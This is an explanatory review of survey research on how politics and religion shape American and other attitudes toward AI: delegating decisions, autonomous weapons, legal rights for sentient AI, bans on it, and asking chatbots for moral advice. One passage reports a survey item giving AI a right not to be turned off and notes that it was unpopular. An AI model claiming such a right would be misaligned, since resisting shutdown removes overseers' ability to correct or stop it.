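In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI (Travis M., *What's scaring people about AI?*). Conservatism had no notable correlation with concern about giving AI more and more control over society. Neither general, fiscal nor social conservatism predicted people's average concern across the 16 problems, though more conservative people were less worried about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16).

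Travis M. lists only correlations stronger than 0.15, so one of 0.13 would not appear. The model of average concern also included three overlapping measures of conservatism together, which made each less likely to be significant. Concern is only indirect evidence about delegation, because a person can worry about society handing too many decisions to machines and still let an AI system plan her holiday.

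In Toronto, Canada, people on the right were slightly more favourable to AI. *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence* (Mansell, Beyer and colleagues) analysed a survey of about 5,400 residents, run in June and July 2023 by Vox Pop Labs, the company behind the Vote Compass voting guide. Sixty-one per cent of respondents supported the use of AI in general, but when asked whether its use should be encouraged or restricted, 47 per cent chose restriction and 38 per cent encouragement.

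People one standard deviation further right were 0.04 standard deviations more supportive of AI and 0.08 more enthusiastic about encouraging its use. Political position accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in each attitude. Conservative Party voters were about average in their support for AI but more likely than average to want its use encouraged. Voters for the People's Party, which is further right and more populist, were much less supportive than average, though the survey included only 76 of them. On the left, Liberal voters liked AI more than average and New Democrats liked it less.

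Mansell and colleagues also measured openness to experience, a personality trait that includes an interest in new things. Torontonians further to the right were less open, as researchers usually find, but more optimistic about AI. A preference for the familiar therefore doesn't always lead people to dislike AI. The respondents were volunteers from one large city, and only about 11 per cent had voted for either party on the right, so the results may not describe Canadian conservatives in general.

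### When an AI system's verdict suits one side

In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) tested whether people accept an AI system's verdict more readily when it suits their politics. Across three experiments, 804 participants read about a reliable AI system that checks the decisions of judges or bank staff for unusual patterns. Some patterns would trouble liberals, such as a loan manager rejecting an unusual number of same-sex couples, and others would trouble conservatives, such as a judge siding unusually often with people suing companies over pollution.

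In the first experiment, 201 people said whether the judge or loan manager should face an investigation. When the AI system had found something that would trouble liberals, people one standard deviation more conservative were 0.16 standard deviations less willing to investigate. When it had found something that would trouble conservatives, Liu and Moore estimated that the effect of conservatism was 0.31 higher:

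−0.16 + 0.31 = +0.15

Conservatism made people less willing to act on one kind of verdict and more willing to act on the other, by almost the same amount. These estimates control for participants' general attitudes toward AI. Political fit also affected how much participants trusted the AI system and how fair they judged it to be in the second experiment, but the evidence was weaker in the first.

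Conservatives did not trust the AI system less overall. Across both kinds of verdict, the correlation between conservatism and trust was between −0.04 and 0 in all three experiments. A survey could have found conservatives averse to AI or enthusiastic about it, depending on whether it covered only the loan manager or only the pollution judge.

Liu and Moore had expected political fit to matter more to conservatives, but in the first two experiments it mattered more to liberals. The samples included few conservatives, which makes this comparison unreliable. In the first experiment, the average score was 3.3 on a scale from 1 (very left-wing) to 7 (very right-wing). A participant one standard deviation further right scored about 4.6, barely right of centre.

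The experiments also included no scenario in which a human auditor found the same pattern. People may want to investigate conduct they disapprove of, whoever reports it. If so, the experiments show little about AI in particular, but they are still evidence against the idea that conservatives reject important decisions because a machine made them.

Lima and colleagues found a similar split when they changed whom the hiring algorithm favoured. More liberal participants trusted and supported it more when it gave priority to groups that employers had historically discriminated against, and judged it more harshly when it favoured historically privileged groups. In the bail experiment, participants' politics did not significantly change how they judged one type of algorithm compared with another, but their race did. Non-white participants rated an algorithm that favoured marginalised groups more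 highly than white participants did.

Lima and colleagues also told some participants that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to certain groups, but this did not change their opinions of the algorithms. Liberals were already more likely than conservatives to name racial minorities, women and gay people as marginalised. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whom the algorithm should help, and people disagree about the same question when human employers use affirmative action.

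### Weapons and the people who control them

American conservatives in the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues were unusually favourable to autonomous weapons. If they were averse to letting AI make consequential decisions, they should have been especially wary of these weapons, since few decisions are more consequential than whether to kill someone.

A February 2026 poll points the same way. Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. It also reports that 61 per cent of Democrats and 51 per cent of Republicans were very concerned about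 AI errors in military situations where no human could intervene. But the parties were equally likely, at 55 per cent each, to be very concerned about other countries using military AI against the United States.

Republicans were less worried than Democrats about autonomous weapons, but that doesn't mean most Republicans want these weapons to kill without human approval. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement, and only 29 per cent thought AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life.

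Views on the use of force may explain some of the partisan difference. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also measured how hawkish people were, using statements such as the claim that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests.

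More hawkish people were more supportive of military AI. Each one-point increase in hawkishness was associated with 0.17 points more support, with both measured on seven-point scales. Belief in the benefits of AI had a larger effect, at 0.45 points. The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

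Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military use, as Castelo and Ward's explanation would suggest. Instead, support rose by 0.10 points with each extra point of perceived risk. Some people may see AI as dangerous and conclude that their own country's armed forces need it. The two studies asked about different risks, however. Jungherr and colleagues asked about dangers to society, such as unemployment and loss of control, while Castelo and Ward asked how risky it was to rely on AI for a particular task.

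The nine-country study shows that hawkishness, a value unrelated to technology, can predict which decisions people would delegate to AI. American conservatives tend to be more hawkish than liberals, which is a plausible reason for their lower concern about autonomous weapons. But the study's main model doesn't include party or left–right ideology, so it can't show whether conservatives are more supportive of delegating decisions to AI because they are more hawkish.

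Opinions also depend on who would control the AI. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* reports a poll on a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had set limits on the military use of its technology, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. Democrats sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78 to 4 per cent, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 to 14 per cent.

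The partisan gap in support for Anthropic is 64 points, compared with 14 points on concern about autonomous weapons in the Morning Consult poll. The Anthropic question named a member of Donald Trump's cabinet, so many people may have answered according to their opinion of him. It was also about whether a company can restrict the government, not whether a machine should make the decision.

### A general aversion or a judgement of each use?

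Conservatives don't appear to have a consistent, general aversion to letting AI make decisions. Which side is more averse, and by how much, depends on the task and sometimes on whom the decision would help. American social conservatives may still have a slight aversion, particularly to driverless cars, because few later researchers have measured social conservatism in samples large enough to detect one.

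There is fairly strong evidence that people respond to an AI system's purpose, because Liu and Moore, and Lima and colleagues, randomly varied its purpose or verdict. The evidence that people respond to who operates the system is weaker, because none of these researchers described the same system to everyone and randomly varied whether a police force, a technology company or a charity ran it. Such an experiment could also test whether the conservatives in Castelo and Ward's studies distrusted AI or the companies that made it.

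There is even less evidence about AI agents, systems that can book travel or manage subscriptions with little supervision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) covers 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from finding recipes to supporting someone in emotional distress. It considers trust, privacy, economic benefits and experience with AI as reasons people might hand these tasks over, but political values are not among the main factors it lists.

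## Who would give AI legal protection or rights?

American liberals are somewhat more willing than conservatives to give AI systems legal protection, especially when a question assumes that the systems can suffer. But most liberals would probably still refuse to treat an AI system as a legal person, and both sides would put animals and the environment first. People can also want both to protect AI and to restrict it, since banning the building of machines that can suffer would prevent that suffering.

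### Eleven rights for robots

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 Americans on Mechanical Turk about eleven rights that future robots or AI programs might have. These included rights to own assets, make contracts, sue and be sued, speak freely, stay "alive" and be free from cruel treatment. They scored each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and did not ask participants to assume the machines could feel anything.

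On average, participants opposed ten of the eleven rights and supported only the right against cruel treatment. Across all the rights together, liberals and moderates were each at least 0.21 points less opposed than conservatives. Age mattered slightly more, and people over 34 were at least 0.28 points more opposed than younger people.

The most popular right on Lima and colleagues' list, protection from cruelty, is weak evidence that people give AI moral consideration. A person can want to outlaw cruelty to robots for the sake of humans, without thinking that robots matter. Lima and colleagues included this right because of an argument that people who are cruel to lifelike robots may become cruel to one another. Kant had made the same argument about cruelty to animals.

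Participants then read one of four short sets of cards about legal personhood and rated the rights again. The most effective set described things other than humans that already have legal rights, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River. It raised average support by 0.41 points, about twice the smallest political gap in the first round. After reading the cards, liberals and moderates were still at least 0.26 points more supportive than conservatives.

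The cards participants read favored rights, which the researchers partly acknowledge, and no comparison group read neutral material. Some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Still, opinions that shift this much after about a minute and a half of reading can't be very settled, and neither can the political gap.

### Would the law count a sentient AI as a person?

In *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) surveyed 1,061 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. They asked about AI that can feel pleasure and pain, and told participants to assume it exists. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the law should protect the welfare of nine groups. Participants then said whether each group includes at least some "persons", and whether it should have standing (the right to bring a lawsuit) in at least some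 cases. The table counts people who accepted or leaned toward each proposition.

| Group | Desired legal protection (0–100) | Includes some persons (%) | Should be able to sue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 94 | 91 | 91 |
| The environment | 85 | 54 | 61 |
| Non-human animals | 73 | 48 | 48 |
| Humans of the next 100 years | 70 | 64 | 44 |
| Humans in other countries | 68 | 80 | 71 |
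| Unions | 68 | 75 | 82 |
| Humans of the more distant future | 63 | 62 | 41 |
| Sentient AI | 50 | 33 | 35 |
| Corporations | 48 | 54 | 67 |

Participants ranked corporations last for protection, yet two-thirds would let them sue. People evidently don't grant legal powers only to the things they most want to protect, so someone who wouldn't let AI sue may still care whether it suffers.

Liberals wanted significantly more legal protection for sentient AI than conservatives did. The size of this difference is unclear because the coefficient Martínez and Winter report for it appears to be their model's predicted rating for a centrist rather than the effect of politics.

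For personhood, the effect of politics is easier to interpret. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and each step toward the liberal end raised the log-odds of support by 0.098. Log-odds are the same unit that Sippy and colleagues used for their British results on laws. If centrists support personhood at the overall rate of 33 per cent, their log-odds are about −0.69. A strong liberal is three steps from the centre, which gives:

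−0.69 + (3 × 0.098) = −0.40, or about 40 per cent

For a strong conservative, the three steps go the other way:

−0.69 − (3 × 0.098) = −0.98, or about 27 per cent

These figures are approximate. Uncertainty in the slope alone means the true gap between the two ends could be anywhere from about 4 to 22 points. Prolific's users also lean liberal, so both percentages are probably a little high, and the true figure for centrists is likely to be below 33 per cent. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found this lean when they gave the same survey to Prolific users and to a sample that matched the census more closely.

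Politics had no significant effect on views about whether sentient AI should be able to sue. Martínez and Winter suggest that empathy affects judgements about lawsuits less than judgements about personhood. They may be right, but they did not test whether the effect of politics differs between the two judgements. One effect can be significant and the other not, even when they are close in size.

The word "person" may also have affected the results. In another survey, about 6 per cent of American law professors counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law, compared with a third of ordinary Americans in this one. Martínez and Winter think that lawyers and the public probably understand the word differently. A liberal who agrees that some sentient AI systems are persons may mean that they would have inner lives like ours, without having considered whether they should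 own property or be liable for damage. This survey is therefore only a rough guide to how people would judge American bills that would deny AI legal personhood.

### Do AI researchers divide in the same way?

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that put the same questions to 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Subjective experience meant having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. Respondents placed themselves politically from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

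In both groups, people further to the right were less supportive of protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for the systems' own sake. They were also less likely to think these systems should have legal protection from harm or receive personal care. Members of the public who were further to the right were also less likely to support "computing rights", such as access to energy and software updates. These results control for age, gender, religiosity and use of AI.

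Dreksler and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They tested many combinations of traits and opinions without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links would look significant by chance alone. The agreement between the two groups makes the result on welfare more believable. Ignorance of AI is also a poor explanation for the political difference, since AI researchers show the same difference. But only 6 per cent of the researchers who received an invitation took part, so those in the survey may not represent their profession.

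The political links that Dreksler and colleagues highlight mostly concern protection and care. Other rights had little support overall. On a scale from −2 to 2, the public's average was −0.35 for civil and political rights such as voting and −0.40 for the freedom to act autonomously, compared with 0.31 for legal protection from harm. Large majorities wanted AI systems with subjective experience to have duties, such as treating others well and answering for their actions, which suggests that many people are more willing to hold these systems responsible than to give them autonomy.

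### Can people want both control and rights?

The longest-running evidence comes from the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, a national survey by the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies which beings people think deserve moral consideration. In late 2021, the institute asked 1,232 American adults about "sentient robots/AIs", defined as those able to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022). It repeated the survey after ChatGPT had made AI widely familiar (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023).

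Among Americans who gave an opinion in the 2023 AIMS surveys, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, but only 38 per cent supported giving it legal rights. In 2021, about 18 per cent of respondents had no opinion on a typical question about policies to protect AI. If the share was similar in 2023, about 31 per cent of all respondents supported legal rights, close to the third who supported personhood in Martínez and Winter's study.

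Far more people supported banning sentient AI (69 per cent) than giving it rights (38 per cent). The institute ran two surveys in 2023 and has also published a figure of 62 per cent support for a ban that year. At least 7 per cent of people must support both rights and a ban if the higher figure is used, but possibly nobody does if the lower one is. We therefore need to know how the same people answered both questions.

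In 2021 data, Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between moral consideration of sentient AI and caution, which they measured by combining support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot–human hybrids. If support for the ban on sentient AI and support for rights are also unrelated, multiplying the 38 per cent who support rights by either figure for the ban implies that about a quarter of Americans hold both views.

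There is a good reason to support both a pause on advanced AI and a law against tormenting it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on work that might create artificial consciousness because the result could suffer, and his proposal partly inspired the survey's questions on caution. Ruth, the invented nurse who held both views, would agree with him. But respondents said only whether they supported a ban, so people who fear robots and people who pity them could have given the same answer.

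An experiment by Dreksler and colleagues shows more directly that concern for an AI system can make people want less of it. They asked respondents to imagine working for a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. They told one group that the company had safeguards against painful experiences for the model, told another that it had none, and gave a third no further information.

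Among the public, 42 per cent supported the project when given no further information, 48 per cent when told it had safeguards, and 21 per cent when told it had none. AI researchers were also much less supportive when told there were no safeguards. The descriptions were assigned at random, so the missing safeguards must have caused the drop. Respondents may have been partly worried for themselves, since a company that neglects one danger might neglect others, but the description mentioned only the model's suffering.

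The institute's second survey of 2023 asked 1,099 Americans mainly about risk (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). In this survey, by contrast, people who were more cautious about AI, or saw it as more threatening, showed less concern for how humans treat it and were less likely to support a bill of rights for sentient AI. The researchers worry that publicity about the dangers of AI could make people care less about its welfare, though they accept that correlations can't establish this.

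Wording could account for part of the change. In this survey the researchers removed "sentient" from most of the statements about how people should treat AI. Someone who thinks that even robots that feel nothing deserve respect probably likes robots, and so is less likely to fear them. In the same survey, people who were more concerned for AI also tended to trust it more and feel more positively toward it. But the question about a bill of rights did mention sentient AI, and it showed the same negative relationship, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

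Acquiescence may also have hidden a slight negative relationship between caution and moral consideration in 2021. Both measures consisted largely of statements that invited agreement, so people who agree with most statements would have scored high on both. This would have pushed the correlation upward and could have made a slightly negative relationship look like none. Even if caution and moral consideration do conflict slightly, the relationship is too weak to treat them as opposite ends of one scale.

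Some rights conflict with control. One version of the right to life in Lima and colleagues' survey read "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs." That would rule out the off switch that more than four-fifths of both Democrats and Republicans wanted in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The right to life was among the most unpopular of the eleven rights in the survey. The only popular one was protection from cruelty, which is compatible with an off switch.

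### Politics and the two kinds of opinion

The newest AIMS wave, from November and December 2024, surveyed 1,099 people from the institute's usual survey panels and 1,510 from Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues report that 66 per cent of the first group supported banning the development of sentient AI, up from 58 per cent in 2021. In the Prolific group, 57 per cent supported a ban.

In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, also on Prolific, only 31 per cent of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41 per cent disagreed. Their scale had a neutral midpoint. The AIMS questions offered only degrees of agreement and disagreement, plus "no opinion", and the published percentages exclude people who chose "no opinion". Many people who lean only slightly toward a ban would count as supporters in AIMS but as neutral in Dreksler and colleagues' survey.

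Pauketat and colleagues wanted to know why the two samples gave such different answers, so they estimated how much of each difference came from politics, age and other traits. Their results allow a rough estimate of how much politics matters. The Prolific sample was 0.31 points more liberal on a five-point scale. It also showed 0.19 points less concern, on a seven-point scale, for how people treat sentient AI. Its politics should have had the opposite effect, by an amount equal to 26.8 per cent of that difference. The effect of one step toward the conservative end is therefore about:

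(−0.268 × 0.19) ÷ 0.31 = −0.16

"Very liberal" and "very conservative" are four steps apart, so people at the two ends would differ by about 0.65 points in their concern for how people treat sentient AI. They would differ by about 0.6 points in their support for policies to protect it, including legal rights.

Caution rises by only about 0.02 with each step toward the conservative end. Liberals and conservatives therefore differ in how much they would protect sentient AI but hardly differ in how much they want to ban it and similar technologies. This fits the polls in which most Democrats and most Republicans wanted firm control over powerful AI. The estimates come from rounded figures and assume that politics works the same way in both samples, so only the contrast between the estimates deserves much weight.

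Dreksler and colleagues found that members of the public further to the right were less supportive of acting now to regulate AI with subjective experience, and more supportive of governments doing nothing. The left was more favourable both to regulation and to protecting AI. The regulation question did not specify whether the rules would protect humans from the AI or the AI from humans, and the researchers say they can't tell which respondents had in mind.

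### Do liberals have a wider moral circle?

A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests they value for their own sake. Psychologists have found that American liberals tend to extend empathy and compassion more widely than conservatives do, and Martínez and Winter think this explains their results on protection and personhood. If they are right, liberals care more about sentient AI for the same reason they care more about distant strangers or animals.

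Some of the AIMS results support this. In 2021, people who gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment also gave more to sentient AI, and vegans gave sentient AI more consideration than other people did. If concern for one kind of being came at the expense of another, we would expect the opposite. But acquiescence could again have strengthened the correlations, because the statements about animals, the environment and AI had the same form.

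Survey respondents support protecting AI much less than animals or the environment, which seems at first to count against the explanation. In Martínez and Winter's survey, sentient AI scored 23 points below animals and 35 below the environment on desired protection, and they report that both liberals and conservatives were much less favourable to AI than to either. Dreksler and colleagues found an even clearer difference. On their scale from −2 to 2, the public's average support for protecting welfare was 1.61 for animals, 1.59 for the environment and only 0.10 for AI with subjective experience. AI researchers' averages were similar.

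The ranking doesn't contradict the explanation, which concerns differences between people rather than differences between beings. A liberal's moral circle could be wider than a conservative's while AI is at the edge of both. The ranking does show that politics is a minor influence here. In the worked example, about 40 per cent of strong liberals thought that some sentient AIs are persons, which is less than the 48 per cent of all participants who thought that some animals are.

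The ranking also shows that people don't decide what to protect based only on whether it can feel. Participants wanted far more protection for the environment than for an AI system that feels pain, even though rivers and trees feel nothing, as far as anyone knows. If liberals extend their concern to everything that can suffer, an AI's suffering should make more difference than it does. People in both political camps may care more about whether something is alive or was part of the world before humans built anything.

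The 2024 AIMS data pose a more serious difficulty. Respondents rated how much moral concern people should show for eleven kinds of AI, including cleaning robots, personal assistants and digital copies of human brains, none of which were described as sentient. By the same rough calculation as before, liberals showed no more concern for these than conservatives did. This may be because liberals extend moral concern only to beings that can suffer. But in Lima and colleagues' survey, which didn't mention sentience either, liberals were more favourable than conservatives to rights for AI.

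The two surveys' results may differ because one asked about moral concern and the other about rights. Liberals tend to be more comfortable than conservatives with new legal protections, whoever receives them. A liberal who favours laws against discrimination and animal cruelty may also favour a law protecting AI, without feeling more sympathy for AI than a conservative does. The AIMS measures on which liberals scored higher cover both moral concern and rights, combining statements about respect and torture with statements about legal rights and welfare standards.

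Among both the public and AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, people further to the right were more supportive of protecting the welfare of businesses. This doesn't fit the idea that liberals simply care about more kinds of things than conservatives do. Conservatives' support for businesses could reflect loyalty to institutions they trust, as their support for predictive policing may have done.

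Martínez and Winter have the data for a better test because each participant rated all nine groups, but they analysed the effect of politics only on the ratings for AI. They could check whether liberals also gave higher ratings to animals, foreigners and future generations, and whether liberals still rate AI higher once those ratings are held constant. If they don't, their concern for AI is probably part of a wider concern for other groups. If liberals also gave higher ratings to corporations, the more likely explanation would be that they favour legal protection in general or tend to give high ratings.

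### Answering a question about something that may not exist

Apart from Lima and colleagues, the researchers measured support for protection or rights mainly by asking about AI that can feel or have experiences. Many respondents doubt that such AI is possible. In the 2024 AIMS wave, 35 per cent of the usual sample thought sentient AI could exist, 25 per cent thought it couldn't and 40 per cent weren't sure. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 47 per cent of the public said AI would never experience pleasure or pain.

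People who doubt that AI can be sentient could answer survey questions about its rights in either direction. Some may reject rights for AI because they can't take the question seriously. Others may agree that torturing a sentient machine would be wrong because they expect no such machine to exist, so agreeing would require nothing of them. Pauketat and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own survey, and offered a "no opinion" option partly for that reason.

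Most evidence suggests that conservatives are not more doubtful than liberals about AI minds, so doubt probably doesn't explain the political difference without some difference in values. Left–right position did not significantly predict when Dreksler and colleagues' public respondents expected AI to have subjective experience. In the 2024 AIMS data, politics also had little connection with how much mind people saw in existing AI. Religious commitment, which is more common among conservatives, may still affect views of machine minds in other ways.

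Neither result directly measures whether someone accepted the premise of a question about rights. Researchers could ask respondents how likely they think sentient AI is before asking what the law should do about it, then compare liberals and conservatives who give the same probability. They could also describe a specific system and randomly vary whether the description says scientists agree that it feels pain. If liberals and conservatives responded differently to the same evidence of suffering, that would be stronger evidence that values explain the difference.

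## How does religious commitment shape views of AI?

Americans who are more religious are more likely to want a ban on AI that could have experiences, and among believers, the more devout tend to see AI as more of a threat. Yet religious Americans also ask chatbots for moral advice more often. These findings are less certain than those on political party because they come from only a few surveys, which measured religion in different ways.

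### What "religious" can mean

A survey can record which religion people belong to, how often they worship or pray, how religious they consider themselves, or whether they hold particular beliefs, such as that God made humans in his own image. Someone can be religious by one of these measures and not by another. For example, a person who belongs to no church may pray every night and be certain that she has a soul.

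Religious membership, attendance and belief could each affect opinion about AI for a different reason. Members of a church may hear its leaders' views on AI, and people who often attend services may be used to asking others for guidance. Someone who believes that only humans have souls has a direct reason to doubt that a machine could deserve rights. A survey with one general question about religion can't separate these influences.

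Many polls don't report religion. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) called the data on public views of AI consciousness limited and asked pollsters to break down results by religious affiliation, age and politics. At the time, every public poll on the subject came from the United States or Britain.

### Christians and people with no religion

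In 2019 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, published a survey of Americans that recorded their religious affiliation. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* includes a regression that predicts support for developing AI from religion, age, sex, race, education, employment, party, income and computing experience. *General attitudes toward AI* lists the groups that the researchers compared. The table shows some of the differences in support, measured in standard deviations, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

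| Group | Compared with | Difference in support | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No religious affiliation | Christians | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Other religions | Christians | 0.14 | −0.02 to 0.30 |
| Born-again Christians | Other Christians | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.08 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| Four-year college graduates | High school education or less | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
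| People with computing experience | People without it | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.42 |

People with no religion were slightly more supportive than Christians of the same age, education and party. If we picked one person with no religion and one otherwise similar Christian at random, the person with no religion would be more supportive about 55 per cent of the time. The difference between Democrats and Republicans was about the same size.

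Born-again Christians hardly differed from other Christians. Because born-again Christians are more likely than other Americans to be Republicans, some of their wariness may appear in the table as an effect of party. But the result shows no sign that evangelical faith adds much to the effects of being Christian and Republican.

GovAI's respondents answered years before most people had used a chatbot, and the question was about developing AI, not regulating it.

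### Do more religious people want more control?

Dreksler and colleagues measured religious commitment by asking people to rate how religious they were from 1 to 7. More religious members of the public were more supportive of governments acting now to regulate AI with subjective experience, and also of banning it. These results control for left–right position, age, gender and use of AI.

Religious Americans tend to be more conservative than others, but conservatism was associated with less support for regulating such AI. Religion may therefore be one reason most Republicans support regulation even though conservatives tend to distrust government. In that case, the gap in support between the parties would be wider if Republicans were no more religious than Democrats.

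The lack of any correction for the number of tests matters here. This part of the survey had 14 statements about what governments and developers should do and about the risks of such AI. If religiosity had no effect on any of them, the expected number of significant results at the usual 5 per cent level would be:

14 × 0.05 = 0.7

Dreksler and colleagues highlight two such results for the public, only slightly more than chance would produce. The two aren't independent, since someone who wants a ban will probably also want regulation. Each person saw only half of the statements, so about 360 members of the public answered each of these two.

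Among AI researchers, the more religious were more likely to agree that governments should encourage the development and use of AI with subjective experience. This seems to contradict the public's answers, but chance alone would produce about one significant result. The result could also be real, because devout people who choose careers in AI are unlikely to think the technology offends God.

Religiosity did not significantly predict when either group expected AI to have subjective experience. Expecting such AI soon therefore doesn't seem to be why religious members of the public want a ban. But the measure shows when people expect such AI better than whether they think it is possible, because some respondents had to name the years by which it would become 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely and couldn't answer "never". A believer who thinks no machine could have an inner life would have had to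 choose a distant year.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whose opinion should count in deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience. More religious members of the public gave more weight to policymakers, philosophers of mind and the public. People further to the right tended to give less weight to almost every group, including philosophers of mind. The list did not include clergy or theologians, so religious respondents who would have preferred their opinion could not choose them.

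The AIMS surveys by the Sentience Institute also suggest that religion sometimes matters separately from politics. In the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that religiosity predicted only some attitudes to AI, while age and gender were more consistent predictors. In the 2023 survey on risk, being religious significantly predicted at least five of eight measures in a model that also included political orientation.

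Pauketat and colleagues designed three of those eight measures to capture caution, threat and the risk of extinction. The other five covered trust, positive feelings, how much mind people saw in chatbots and similar systems, and concern for how people treat AI. Being religious must therefore have predicted at least two measures that weren't about danger. A count of significant results doesn't show whether religious people were warmer or colder toward AI on those measures.

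### Playing God

Some religious people may object to the act of creating AI as well as to its effects. *God or the Machine*, published in January 2026, reports two surveys that explored this. The first measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second asked 411 religious Americans how much of a threat they thought AI was. In both countries, more religious respondents tended to have more negative attitudes toward AI.

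In the American survey, the researchers considered three possible reasons for the link. Religious people may be less morally progressive, may believe that God created humans in his image, or may dislike "playing God", which means taking over powers they think belong to God or nature. The researchers conclude that social identity and moral attitudes toward interfering with nature may help explain the link.

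These reasons support different policies. Someone who thinks that building a mind is playing God has a reason to support a ban even if the mind would be harmless. The belief that only humans bear God's image is a reason to refuse AI legal personhood, but people who hold it could happily use AI as a tool. Moral progressivism is close to a political value, so if it explains much of the link between religion and views of AI, part of religion's apparent effect is an effect of cultural conservatism.

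The causation could run in the other direction, because people who already dislike AI may use the phrase "playing God" to express their dislike. The American study also included only religious people, so it can show that the devout see more of a threat than the less devout, but not how either group compares with atheists.

### Human uniqueness and machines with spirits

The belief that humans are unique is a more direct reason to deny AI moral or legal standing. Pauketat and Anthis cite earlier research showing that people who held this belief more strongly were more likely to deny that AI could have emotions and had more negative attitudes toward AI. Survey results for religious people in general are weaker. Dreksler and colleagues found that more religious AI researchers were slightly less likely to agree that AI with subjective experience should receive the same respect as people, but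 they don't highlight a similar result for the public.

One reason may be that people don't need to be religious to put humans first. An atheist can think that only a living brain produces feelings, or can favour humans because she is one. In the 2021 AIMS survey, 80 per cent of those with an opinion agreed that AI should be subservient to humans. That majority is too large to consist only of devout people.

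Some spiritual beliefs have the opposite effect. Techno-animism is the belief that machines can have spirits, and some scholars trace it to a combination of Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, and Japanese engineers' humanlike robots. The AIMS survey measured it with two statements, one of which was "Artificial beings contain a spirit." Pauketat and colleagues found that Americans who agreed gave AI more moral consideration. Techno-animism predicted this more strongly and consistently than the tendency to see humanlike qualities in machines.

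This is partly a matter of definition, since a person who thinks a robot has a spirit is already close to thinking that its treatment matters. Even so, the result shows why answers to a general question about religion might be only weakly related to views of AI. Suppose one very religious woman believes God gave souls only to humans, and another believes spirits live in rivers, trees and computers. Both would choose 7 on a seven-point scale of religiosity, but they would probably disagree about rights for AI, and their answers would partly cancel out.

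### Asking a chatbot for moral advice

Zheng, Law and colleagues (*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, 2026) preregistered a prediction that religious people would be more open to involving machines in moral questions. They surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, using quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

In both studies, participants who rated themselves as more religious asked chatbots for moral advice more often, as did those who scored higher on religious behaviour, an average of how often they prayed and attended services. Participants reported how often they sought this advice on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more).

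Zheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to a habit of consulting others. They found that more religious people were also more inclined to seek moral advice from 13 other sources, none of which was religious or involved AI. Someone who already takes dilemmas to family and friends may consult a chatbot as well without trusting it more than them. Religious people were also more likely to regard chatbots as a moral authority, which explains a smaller part of why they asked chatbots more often.

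Zheng and colleagues had considered several other explanations. For example, people who think moral truths are objective may care less about who delivers them, and so accept them from a machine as readily as from a priest. Religious people may also be more inclined to sense a mind in something without a body. Neither is among the two explanations they single out in their conclusions.

The study may exaggerate the role of consulting others because participants used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", to report how often they prayed, attended services, asked a chatbot and asked each of the other sources. People who tend to choose high numbers would seem to do all of these things often. That tendency can't easily explain the whole result, because participants rated how religious they were on a different scale, and that rating still predicted how often they asked chatbots.

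Asking for advice is also a weak form of delegation, since the person still makes the decision. The kind of machine may matter too. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing a robot preacher weakened people's religious commitment. A believer who asks a chatbot a private question may not be willing to accept a machine as a preacher.

The moral advice result is compatible with the finding that more religious people see AI as more of a threat. Many people use products they worry about, and a believer could fear what AI will do to society while asking a chatbot how to make peace with her brother.

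### Reminders of God

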